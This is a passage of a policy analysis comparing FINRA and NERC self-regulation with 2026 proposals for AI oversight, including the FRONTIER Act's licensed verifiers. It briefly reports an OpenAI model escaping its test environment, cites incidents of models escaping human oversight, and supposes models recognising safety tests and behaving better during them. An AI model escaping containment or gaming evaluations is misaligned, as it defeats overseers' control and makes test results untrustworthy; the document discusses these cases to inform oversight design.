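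The court decided only whether to protect Alpine while the lawsuit continued. It left open whether FINRA's structure is constitutional and whether FINRA can impose lesser penalties before SEC review. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025. That December, the Sixth Circuit cited *Alpine* as an example of how a firm can challenge a private enforcer by suing over severe harm in its own case.

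The ruling affects few cases, since FINRA expelled only one firm in 2025, but it covers FINRA's most severe penalty. It requires a public official to decide before the harm becomes irreversible. Brokers could try the same argument against a FINRA rule that takes effect on filing, but they would have to show damage that a later SEC suspension could not undo.

Earlier review has drawbacks. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, writes that "the constitutional cure threatens the underlying justification" for self-regulation, because each added approval or appeal makes the private body slower and more like an agency. Earlier review of expulsions could also harm investors, since a dishonest firm might keep dealing with customers while the SEC considers its case, unless the SEC takes action of its own.

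### Whether FERC's missing power is a weakness

FERC can reject a NERC standard because it disagrees with the policy, but it cannot rewrite one. The coal and horseracing cases did not involve this combination.

| System | Can the agency refuse a rule on policy grounds? | Can the agency rewrite a rule? | Main rulings on rule-writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, 1935 law (wages and hours) | No | No | Struck down in 1936 |
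| Coal, 1937 law (prices) | Yes | Yes | Upheld in 1940 |
| Horseracing, original law | No | No | Struck down by the Fifth Circuit in 2022 |
| Horseracing, amended law | Yes, mainly by changing the rules | Yes | Upheld by the Fifth and Sixth Circuits |
| FINRA | Within limits, and it can also change the rules | Yes | Upheld by several appeals courts |
| NERC | Yes | No, but it can order a new standard | Not at issue in these cases |

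Someone challenging NERC could argue that an agency must be able to "approve, disapprove, or modify" private proposals, a phrase courts still use. FERC cannot modify NERC's proposals, and the Fifth Circuit treated the power to modify rules as what fixed the defect in the horseracing law.

But the FTC originally had a more serious problem, because it had to accept the Authority's policy choices. FERC can reject NERC's, and no standard binds anyone until FERC approves it. In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court required that the agency keep "decision-making power", and FERC appears to have it. FERC's inability to rewrite standards is a constitutional weakness, but it probably doesn't make the arrangement unconstitutional.

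An old standard that FERC no longer supports would be harder to defend. FERC can order NERC to submit a change but cannot delete the standard on its own, so companies could remain bound by a rule that only the private body wants. FERC could respond that it originally approved the standard. A challenger might also object to FERC's duty to give "due weight" to NERC's expertise, but that duty does not oblige FERC to accept NERC's conclusions.

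NERC's penalties are easier to defend than expulsion by FINRA, because FERC has at least 30 days to review or stay them before they take effect.

### Presidential control of the agencies

The case for override assumes that the supervising agency answers to the public. In June 2026, the Supreme Court gave the president much more control over many such agencies. President Trump had fired the two Democratic members of the FTC, including Rebecca Slaughter, although the law let him remove commissioners only for cause. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court held 6–3 that this restriction was unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the restriction.

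The majority reasoned that the president must be able to remove officials who exercise the president's power. In Chief Justice John Roberts's view, officials the president could not remove would not answer to the president, and voters could not hold the president responsible for what they do (Democracy Docket, *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*). The ruling covers the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, according to the law firm Sidley (*The End of the Independent Agency*). The Court gave the Federal Reserve and the federal courts as examples of offices that do not necessarily have executive power (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The SEC and FERC both enforce federal law, so the reasoning almost certainly applies to them.

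This strengthens one part of the answer to the legitimacy objection. The elected president can now replace the commissioners who approve or override an SRO's rules, so those commissioners are more directly accountable to the public.

A commissioner who resists the president's wishes about a FINRA rule can lose the job, which weakens the claim that the SEC's power to override FINRA's rules is a neutral safeguard. An administration could use that power to protect investors, but it could also use it to help a favoured firm or remove a rule its supporters dislike. A president who wants weak rules may not need override at all, since the SEC can stop ordering new ones.

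Legal procedure limits this control. The SEC must publicly give its reasons when it rewrites a FINRA rule, and a court can set aside the decision if those reasons are not good enough. The president cannot dismiss FINRA's governors directly, and the SEC needs cause to remove one. FERC cannot rewrite NERC's standards, so a president who wanted a particular change would still need NERC to draft it.

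*Slaughter* may also encourage challenges to the private bodies themselves. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) argues that FINRA exercises executive power though its officers are not appointed as the Constitution requires. Morgan's employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, made the same argument in a 2026 brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar claim about the horseracing authority. It held that the appointment rules apply to a corporation only if it is part of the government. Under Supreme Court precedent, that depends on whether the government created the corporation by special law, for government purposes, and kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. FINRA's member firms and its own board choose its governors, so FINRA would probably count as private too. If the government chose most of the governors in order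 to make FINRA more accountable, FINRA could become part of the government and have to follow the appointment rules.

### Testing the double deference argument

Courts review an agency's approval of an SRO's rule much like any other agency action. Hammond's *Double Deference in Administrative Law* identifies three common reasons for judges to defer to agencies: the agency is the expert, it answers to an elected president, or Congress meant it to decide. Hammond argues that courts apply these reasons without considering the SRO's role. If the agency has largely adopted the SRO's analysis, the court is in effect deferring to a private body that has expertise but does not answer to the president. Courts may even defer more than usual because an SRO took part.

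If she is right, courts should rarely catch an agency that skips its own analysis, but several rulings suggest they sometimes do. In *Susquehanna*, a court rejected the SEC's uncritical reliance on an SRO's analysis, and in 2025 another court threw out the SEC's approval of a formula for funding the Consolidated Audit Trail. In April 2026, a federal court in Kentucky found the horseracing authority's original fee formula "arbitrary and capricious", according to FBT Gibbons. The racetrack company Churchill Downs had sued after receiving a bill of roughly $2 million.

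The law has also changed since Hammond wrote in 2016 that the private nondelegation doctrine "offers no real check" on SROs. The doctrine has led Congress to amend the horseracing law and has limited FINRA's power to expel firms. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. Judges still defer to agencies' reasonable judgments about facts and policy, which matter more for most SRO rules.

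The successful lawsuits show that courts can review an SRO's work closely, but not that they usually do. The challengers were businesses with a lot of money at stake. A court is unlikely to examine a rule that nobody opposed, such as FINRA's 2026 underwriting changes. To test Hammond's argument properly, researchers would need a random sample of approved rules and evidence of how much independent analysis the agency did on each.

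The horseracing rulings give Hammond some new support. The Sixth Circuit wrote that its conclusion did not depend on how strictly the FTC supervised. It was enough that the FTC had the power to take control. Under this reasoning, the agency decides how closely to supervise and can leave most decisions to the private body.

Hammond also notes that the law treats SROs inconsistently. Courts often give them the same immunity from lawsuits as government bodies, but do not usually hold them to the constitutional limits on government. The Sixth Circuit left open whether the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, applies to the horseracing authority.

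### What a court ruling can settle

Courts answer only part of the legitimacy objection, because they decide whether a system is lawful and not whether Congress was wise to authorise it. They are most useful on who authorised a private rule-writer, since they can determine whether Congress gave it power in a way the Constitution allows.

Courts enforce only a minimum standard for whose interests the private body hears. Opponents of the horseracing authority argued that people with a financial stake in racing were regulating their competitors, as in *Carter Coal*. The Fifth Circuit rejected the claim because the statute has rules against conflicts of interest and the opponents relied only on biographies of the people involved. An industry majority on FINRA's board would give challengers a better argument, though the SEC's final say over the rules would be a strong defence. Courts are very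 unlikely to decide how many seats investors should have.

Courts can also confirm that an agency has the power to refuse or change a rule. If someone sues, courts can check whether the agency gave good reasons for approving a particular rule. They cannot make an agency look for weak rules that no one has challenged.

Courts have done more to protect regulated firms' ability to appeal than the public's. *Alpine* protected a brokerage's chance of a meaningful review. But anyone who sues must show a concrete injury, and the Fifth Circuit agreed that a racetrack's preference for Texas's safety rules over the national ones was "no injury at all". An investor who merely thinks FINRA's rules are too weak would face the same obstacle.

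Brokers, horsemen, racetracks and state governments brought most of these constitutional cases, generally complaining that a private body had too much power. The doctrine they helped develop does little for people harmed by an SRO's leniency, such as the investors who bought Stanford's certificates while NASD and the SEC had warnings on file.

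## What the AI proposals of 2026 take from FINRA and NERC

Most of the 2026 proposals that cite FINRA would create a single private body, supervised by a federal agency, to set safety standards for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan U.S. House bill, would instead have the Commerce Department license several private verifiers and approve their methods. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

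### Thomas's self-regulatory organization

Mark Thomas wrote the most detailed plan for a single body and revised it between April and July. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas 2026) first proposed building on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members included every major frontier developer except xAI. Congress would create a new agency to supervise the forum and would require every developer above certain thresholds to join.

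The forum's rules could, for example, require extra pre-release tests for any model that scored above a set level on a biological risk benchmark. A developer that skipped the tests could face a fine or have its model suspended. The agency would review full rule proposals, but small changes, such as updates to a benchmark, could take effect immediately, as many of FINRA's do.

In the July version of Thomas's proposal, the SRO's technical staff would draft the rules, its board would adopt them, and the supervising agency would have to approve every new rule. The agency could ask for a rule on a particular topic by a legal deadline, much as FERC does with a directive. If the SRO's response was inadequate, the agency could write the rule itself, as the SEC can.

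This combination would prevent the standoffs that can occur between FERC and NERC. If Thomas's agency asked for a rule on testing models that developers use only internally, and the board sent back a weak one, the agency could strengthen the rule itself. FERC would have to remand the draft and wait for another. The agency's power would resemble the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's power over futures exchanges. Thomas would limit it to subjects within the SRO's legal remit and require public comment, stated reasons and judicial review.

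Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three. Thomas takes this majority from FINRA, which has since asked the SEC to let it drop its own non-industry majority. The April plan gave each company a seat, but in the July plan the companies elect their governors together, so that no single firm can easily push through a rule that favours it. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote or hold seats.

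A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the independent ones. Thomas sees this as the best way to find independent people the industry respects. But it would let industry governors block any candidate they expected to be too strict, which FINRA's industry governors cannot do while they are in the minority. The agency could veto a candidate but not choose one.

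Thomas's funding plan is closer to NERC's than to FINRA's. Companies that provide computing power would pay a levy and pass the cost on to their customers, much as electricity consumers ultimately pay for NERC. The agency would approve the budget, and Congress would set a minimum and maximum rate. Thomas also borrows from NERC a standing committee of the industry's own technical experts. Its members would be safety officers from each developer, who could report new risks directly to the board.

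Thomas would build the supervising agency from part of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that evaluates advanced models. CAISI has relevant expertise but has been unstable. Its director resigned in July 2026 after about three months (Kahn 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). If CAISI could not keep its staff, it would struggle to write a rule when the SRO failed to write one.

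The plan needs an act of Congress to make membership compulsory and the rules binding. Thomas suggests that, in the meantime, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, protected from antitrust lawsuits. CAISI would approve the group's standards, and the government could refuse to buy from developers that did not follow them. This early version would not be a full SRO, because a developer willing to lose government contracts could still ignore the standards.

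### Google, Hassabis and the Treasury

Google proposed a FINRA-style body, called a "FARO", in a June 2026 white paper on federal AI policy. According to Thomas, the body's rules would apply to foreign models as well as American ones. In the long run, each country would test its own companies' models and accept other countries' decisions about theirs. Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks the same month, but only Google's used the FINRA structure.

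In July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, made a similar proposal in a personal essay. The leading AI companies would fund a standards body whose board included independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. The body would decide which models count as frontier, and develop and run tests for them. It would work with government agencies and national laboratories on national security.

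Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, testing could become compulsory for any model distributed in the United States. NERC's standards also began as voluntary, but Hassabis hopes to move much faster. He told Axios he wanted the body running before the end of 2026.

Kahn describes how the body would test models but does not mention a step at which a public agency would approve each standard. Federal supervision could mean anything from a veto over every rule to an occasional meeting. The essay still won broad support from the industry, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both called it "thoughtful".

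The Trump administration was considering a related plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. It would create an independent AI regulator reporting to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on anonymous sources. Officials wanted a more predictable system after the government used export controls in June to make Anthropic temporarily disable two models.

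Financial firms worried about AI-enabled cyberattacks would help set the standards alongside AI companies. This makes the plan more like NERC, whose ballots include large electricity customers, than FINRA. It was still unclear what tests the body would require, who would fund it or what the SEC would do. The SEC knows how to supervise an SRO, but as Thomas points out, it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge a model's ability to help with cyber or biological attacks.

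On July 20, the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, and President Trump had not yet seen it. The administration was also considering other proposals. Ten days later, Thomas said the plan was still under review.

### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with two more sponsors from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026). The bill divides developers into three tiers, each of which also has the duties of the tiers below it. The bill's financial thresholds apply to a company and its affiliates over the previous three years.

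| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained, or began training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year |
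| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |

The Secretary of Commerce would appoint a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to run the system. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if better techniques let developers train dangerous models with less computing power. Thomas's SRO plan starts from the same number of operations, but the supervising agency would eventually replace that threshold with a test of what models can do.

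The bill provides for two kinds of AI verifier. The annual auditor checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and needs no licence. An IVO has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the developer's other safeguards are good enough, including for models the developer uses only internally.

The developer writes its own framework, subject to minimum requirements that the Under Secretary sets, and no official has to approve it. But a developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation.

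### How an IVO gets and keeps a licence

An applicant must submit a plan that covers:

- the benchmarks, metrics and other methods it will use to judge a developer;
- how it will have developers correct problems, and check that they have;
- how it will keep its methods up to date;
- its subcontractors and the technical qualifications of everyone who will do the work.

The Under Secretary can license an applicant only if they find that it is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Panels of experts on particular risks could advise the Under Secretary on this decision.

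The bill defines the acceptable level as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. A catastrophe is roughly a single incident in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a loss of control over the model.

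Congress would therefore set the principle, but much would depend on the IVO's estimates. Suppose a model is expected to produce $50 billion in benefits but could contribute to an attack that causes $500 billion in damage. An IVO that puts the chance of the attack at 5% would expect $25 billion in harm and could find the safeguards acceptable, while one that puts it at 15% would expect $75 billion and could not. The bill does not prescribe this calculation or explain how to weigh deaths against economic benefits, so an IVO would have to address partly political questions in its plan.

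The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to issue the licensing regulations, using the ordinary federal process of public notice and comment. The regulations would have to include minimum requirements for assessments and rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding. The public could comment on these standards, which every IVO would have to meet, but the bill does not require public comment on an individual IVO's plan.

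The regulations must also list the findings that require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence. These include a misleading plan, a serious failure to follow it, a loss of independence and obsolete methods. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate solution, and the developer had ignored it.

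That last ground gives an IVO a strong reason to report problems and makes the licence depend partly on results. FINRA and NERC face no similar rule. The SEC did not suspend NASD's registration over the Nasdaq dealers' conduct, and FINRA kept its registration after it missed the Stanford fraud.

An IVO's main risk would be losing its licence, because the bill sets fines for developers but none for IVOs. The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except in cases of death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence". SROs often have similar immunity.

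### What an assessment can change

An IVO would report its findings to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it had done, or planned to do, about any recommended corrections. The IVO would then have seven days to judge whether that was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send the Under Secretary its response, including the IVO's opinion, and publish a version of the report with sensitive details removed.

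If new information undermined an earlier conclusion, the IVO would have to report again within seven days. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check the IVO's findings or after a serious incident. These reports and assessments would give officials regular evidence of whether their approvals were working, which the GAO found missing from the SEC's supervision of FINRA.

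The IVO's recommendations do not bind the developer the way a FINRA rule binds a broker. The bill penalizes a developer for failing to respond, but not for responding that it disagrees. The text is not entirely consistent, because an applicant must explain in its plan how it will go about "prescribing" corrections, while its later reports only recommend them. The Under Secretary must also write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which could give the recommendations more force.

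If an IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model but does not have to. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains that a provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only with a new finding. The developer can ask for a quick hearing and then go to court. Each violation can cost up to $10 million a day.

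A public official would therefore make the most drastic decision, whether to stop a model. That reduces the constitutional risk, because an IVO would advise the government and exercise little power over developers. The risk would grow if the regulations made an IVO's corrections compulsory without an official's approval.

### Approving a rule or a verifier's plan

FINRA and NERC are the only bodies of their kind in their fields, and the agencies that oversee them, the SEC and FERC, review their rules one by one. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would instead approve an IVO's entire approach in one decision. Because the IVO's plan must explain how it will update its methods, it could probably replace a benchmark without new approval, unless the regulations required that approval.

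Suppose developers find that new models can recognise a common safety test and behave better during it. Thomas's SRO would write one replacement test, which every developer would face once the agency approved it. Competing IVOs could each respond immediately in their own way, but a slow one might keep using the old test. The Under Secretary would then have to set a new minimum requirement or find that the IVO's methods were obsolete and revoke its licence.

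Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, considers this flexibility an advantage because verifiers can improve their methods as the science develops. But different IVOs could reach different verdicts on two similar models. The securities industry has a milder version of this problem, since two SROs can have conflicting rules.

The SEC can edit FINRA's rules, but the bill does not let the Under Secretary edit an IVO's plan. The closest equivalent is the power to set minimum requirements for all IVOs, which lets officials write the text themselves. FERC has no such power over NERC's standards.

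| | FINRA | NERC | Thomas's SRO (July) | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private bodies | One | One, with six Regional Entities | One | Several competing IVOs |
| Who writes the standards | FINRA, with a vote of its board | Drafting teams, subject to an industry ballot and the trustees | Technical staff, with a vote of the board | Each IVO proposes its own methods, above a public minimum |
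| What the agency approves | Each rule, though some take effect on filing | Each standard | Each rule | The IVO's whole plan, as part of its licence |
| How the agency can override | Rewrite a rule | Order a new standard | Order a rule, then write it if the SRO fails to | Set minimum requirements or revoke the licence |
| Who governs | Public majority, which FINRA wants to end | Independent trustees | Independent majority | Leaders who are independent of the AI industry |
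| Who pays | Member firms | Electricity users, through assessments | Users of computing power, through a levy | Developers, who choose and retain an IVO |

The last two rows show how far the FRONTIER Act departs from self-regulation. FINRA, NERC and Thomas's SRO all give the industry a formal role in writing the rules and try to balance that role with public or independent members. The bill keeps the industry out of the verifiers but lets each developer choose the one that will judge it. A developer could therefore look for a more lenient IVO, which a broker cannot do because it has no alternative to FINRA.

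The bill addresses this danger through conflict-of-interest rules and annual GAO reports on the IVO market. The reports would cover how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are of the industry.

Having several IVOs would make revocation a more realistic threat than it is for FINRA, because a developer could move to another verifier. But if only one or two IVOs had the staff to assess the largest developers, the Under Secretary might hesitate to close either of them.

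Developers would benefit if the Under Secretary failed to act. The bill requires a developer to have an IVO starting one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO able to take on a client, or 90 days after the developer becomes very large, whichever is later. It sets no deadline for granting that first licence. Even if the Under Secretary issued the regulations on time and licensed an IVO the same day, existing developers could go without an IVO for about 18 months after the bill became law.

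### State law and the bill's progress

The term "independent verification organization" also appears in California's SB-813, a bill that Thomas describes as stopping short of an SRO. Under that bill, a state commission would set standards for IVOs and license them. Participation would be voluntary for developers, and those that took part could gain some protection from lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act makes verification compulsory for the largest developers and gives the legal protection to the IVOs instead.

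The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. State legislatures would lose much of their control over who verifies AI developers, although state attorneys general could request the IVOs' reports and sue developers that broke the federal law.

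The House sent the bill, H.R. 9925, to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its science committee on the day its sponsors introduced it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, pressed for a committee session in September to amend the bill and vote on it. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that he wanted to add requirements for containing models during testing. His push came after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment in an incident that also involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

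Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated version of the bill on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The licensing provisions could still change from the July text. On December 1, she argued that Democrats should not wait until 2028 to write rules for AI. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

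## Whether approval and override would give AI verifiers legitimacy

Approval and override would make a public official responsible for an AI verifier's standards, which partly answers the objection that a private verifier lacks legitimacy. But the answer is weak if officials cannot judge the standards they approve, or if they take so long that a standard is out of date by the time it is approved. Both problems are more serious for AI than for brokers or the power grid.

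### The case for public approval of private standards

Joseph Hoefer, a principal at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, describes the bargain as "delegate expertise, not sovereignty" in *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026). Under his proposal, a private body would test models, develop benchmarks and recommend action. A federal agency could approve, reject or rewrite any binding rule, and would review serious penalties before they took effect. The law would expire after five years unless Congress voted to keep the body.

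An expiry date would improve on FINRA and NERC, whose authority Congress has never had to renew, but it only helps if Congress creates the body. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration circulated a draft executive order calling for an AI self-regulatory organization, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. A body founded by executive order or voluntary agreement would lack the explicit legislation behind FINRA and NERC.

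Supporters also argue that the government lacks the expertise to do the work itself. The paper abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) argues that AI companies know more than officials, that federal rulemaking is too slow, and that government institutions are poorly suited to the research that good tests require. Thomas adds that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. He concedes that Congress could in theory free an ordinary agency from its limits on pay, funding and procedure, but notes that it never has.

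The argument for relying on private expertise is hard to reconcile with the promise that an agency will have the final say. If officials don't know enough to write a standard on dangerous biology, they may not know enough to recognise a bad one. An agency could still review standards it couldn't write, because judging a draft is easier than writing it. But in *Susquehanna*, the SEC approved a plan without checking the private body's analysis, even though the plan concerned fees and dividends, which the SEC understands far better than any agency yet understands AI.

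Supporters also disagree about where a verifier's independence should come from. Because the president can now dismiss the heads of most agencies, Thomas relies on the private board to protect standards from political swings, and only the board could remove its members. This would help if a president wanted weak tests, but voters would have no way to replace the people who adopt the rules. The agency would therefore have to judge the rules itself rather than approve them automatically.

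### The coalition letter

On September 16, 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the U.S. Senate asking that any AI law "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. They cited incidents that summer in which AI models escaped human oversight, and companies' incomplete disclosure of such events. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Institute for Family Studies and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which posted the letter on its website (ARI (2026)).

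Those incidents are good evidence against letting developers write their own rules, but weaker evidence against verifiers independent of them. The signatories themselves want independent audits to be compulsory, but they object to companies deciding what the auditors check for.

Thomas could reply that under his plan the government does set the standards, because no rule binds anyone until an official approves it. The signatories would probably answer that companies would still help choose which drafts the official sees. The record of FINRA and NERC supports the signatories, because industry has most of its influence before a rule reaches the agency.

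The FRONTIER Act goes further towards meeting the coalition's demand. Officials would write minimum requirements for verifiers and for developers' safety frameworks. But each developer would still choose its own risk thresholds within its framework, so the effect would depend on how strict the minimums were. The bill conflicts with another of the coalition's demands, that states remain free to go beyond federal law. The letter does not explain how the government would find the experts to write good standards.

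Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts that a self-regulatory organization could be part of AI regulation, but never all of it. He warns against a system that favours a few established companies at the public's expense.

One reply to this worry is that companies already shape AI policy through what *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model* calls "opaque lobbying", and that a formal process would give outsiders a structured role. Public filings would make the companies' influence easier to see. But the process would help outsiders only if they used it, and the SEC's order on FINRA's 2026 underwriting changes cited only letters from industry groups. AI companies could also keep lobbying Congress and the supervising agency in private.

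### Speed against accountability

Frazier, writing for the Cato Institute, argues that loose government supervision lets a private body exercise public power without enough accountability, while tight supervision adds the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. Frazier expects the government to supervise an AI body tightly, because blocking a model could cost a company billions of dollars.

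Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, see the same conflict in every form of AI governance. Accountability tends to slow governance down, and the people with the deepest expertise often have interests that differ from the public's. Mueller and Yoo favour voluntary standards like those that govern much of the internet. Because nobody has to follow these standards, they largely avoid the legitimacy objection, but they also cannot protect the public from a developer that refuses to comply.

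FINRA's history partly supports Frazier. Congress tightened the SEC's supervision after self-regulation fell short, and a disputed rule can now take eight months. But close supervision does not slow every decision. The SEC approved FINRA's new margin rules for day traders 106 days after FINRA filed them, and many smaller changes take effect on filing. After the *Alpine* ruling, FINRA also added a safeguard this way. On June 2, 2025, it filed a rule to put certain expulsions on hold and designated it "non-controversial", which made it effective on filing (SEC (2025)).

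Frazier would let private experts update technical standards continuously, while any decision to suspend a model or exclude a developer would stay with a federal agency or wait for its prompt review. But a technical update can itself keep a model off the market.

### Tightening one biology threshold

Suppose a verifier tests models with questions about making a dangerous pathogen, and developers must add safeguards to any model that scores 60% or more. New experiments then show that models scoring 40% give beginners real help. The verifier wants to lower the threshold to 40%, so developers would have to add safeguards to a model that scores 50%.

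If the verifier were an SRO under the SEC's procedure, it might try to put the change into effect on filing by calling it non-controversial. The SEC would then have 60 days to suspend the change. But the verifier would struggle to justify that label, because the developer of the 50% model would have an obvious reason to object.

If its rules needed advance approval, the verifier would have two business days to post its filing online, according to an SEC release in the Federal Register. The SEC would then have 15 days to send the notice for publication and 45 days to make its first decision, for a total of about 62 days. Extensions and formal proceedings could bring the total to 257 days. These totals are maximums, not counting a few days for printing, and the SEC can act sooner.

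They also leave out the work done before the filing. FINRA's *Rulemaking Process* describes reviews by advisory committees and the board, sometimes followed by a public consultation. FINRA has extended the default consultation period from 45 to 60 days.

Under FERC's procedure, industry voters would normally have to accept the new threshold first, and FERC would then have no deadline for ruling on it. The time from FERC's order to its approval was 258 days for the standard on physical security, 644 for inverter-based generators and 889 for network monitoring. FERC's own review took at least 181 of those days each time. If the voters rejected the 40% threshold, FERC could order the verifier to submit another but could not write one itself.

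The FRONTIER Act would probably let a verifier use the new threshold the same day, because its licensed plan covers how it updates its methods. But the bill has no procedure for changing the plan after licensing, and it does not specify whether the verifier must notify the Under Secretary, get approval or invite public comment. The Under Secretary could settle these questions in the licensing regulations.

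If the new experiments undermined the verifier's earlier finding that a developer's safeguards were adequate, the verifier would have seven days to report this. The developer would then have 21 days to send its response to the Under Secretary, who would have both the report and the response by day 28. If the earlier finding still held, the new threshold might not appear in a report until the next regular assessment, up to six months later. In either case, the developer might not have to follow the recommendation.

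| Procedure | Days until the new threshold applies |
|---|---|
| SEC, effective on filing | 0, though the SEC can suspend it within 60 days |
| SEC, first decision | About 62, or 107 with an extension |
| SEC, after formal proceedings | About 197, or 257 with an extension |
| FERC | No limit; 258 to 889 in three cases |
| FRONTIER Act, verifier updates its own method | 0, if the regulations require no approval |
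| FRONTIER Act, Under Secretary must approve the change | No limit in the bill |
| FRONTIER Act, new minimum for all verifiers | No limit in the bill after the first regulations |

For comparison, the government made Anthropic disable its new model Fable 5 in June 2026, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced the successor about 150 days later, in November. An SEC decision at day 62 or 107 would have come before that announcement, and one at day 197 would have come after it. The slowest of the three FERC cases lasted almost six times as long as those 150 days. One company's releases are a rough guide, but Hassabis's proposal leaves even less time, because its review before a model's release would last up to 30 days, which is shorter than any of the SEC's ordinary deadlines.

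Delay is especially harmful if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Other people can then copy the model, and a stricter threshold adopted later would not remove those copies.

The FRONTIER Act's silence is also dangerous because it could let a verifier loosen its threshold as easily as tighten it. Suppose the Under Secretary licensed a plan after finding the 60% threshold adequate, and the verifier later raised it to 80% to keep a client. If the plan left such updates to the verifier, the approval would cover a standard the Under Secretary had never seen. The Under Secretary could revoke the licence, but might not learn of the change until the next report.

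A sensible rule would let a verifier tighten a threshold immediately but require it to get approval before loosening one. Officials would still need the power to suspend a stricter threshold, because established developers might support one mainly to keep out a rival. This risk is realistic, since NASD enforced its rules selectively against the market makers' competitors in the 1990s.

### Several specialised bodies

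Frazier instead proposes several private bodies, each supervised by an agency that already works in its field. A cybersecurity body might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and a biology body to the Department of Health and Human Services. The Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, would decide which models count as frontier and set a minimum standard for all the bodies. Verifiers could check each other's work, and public performance measures would show which were too lenient or too strict.

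This would help with the pathogen threshold, because a health agency employs people who can judge whether a particular answer would help someone make a weapon. These experts might still lack the skill to design tests of what a model can do, and a poorly designed test can miss a dangerous ability. Some risks also have no obvious agency to oversee them. Frazier lists loss of control among the dangers of frontier AI, but he does not name an agency that would supervise the body for it.

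The developer of a general-purpose model would also have to satisfy several bodies at once. If the biology body finished its work in 30 days and the cybersecurity body took 90, the developer would have to wait 90 days. Frazier recognises that developers might seek the most lenient body, which could lower standards. His common minimum would limit this, but it would bring back the problem of updating a single federal standard quickly.

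### The constitutional objection

Morgan, of the Washington Legal Foundation, thinks a FINRA for AI could not be lawful because "the presidency can't be privatized." He objects that FINRA's own officers are not appointed through the process the Constitution requires, which involves Congress.

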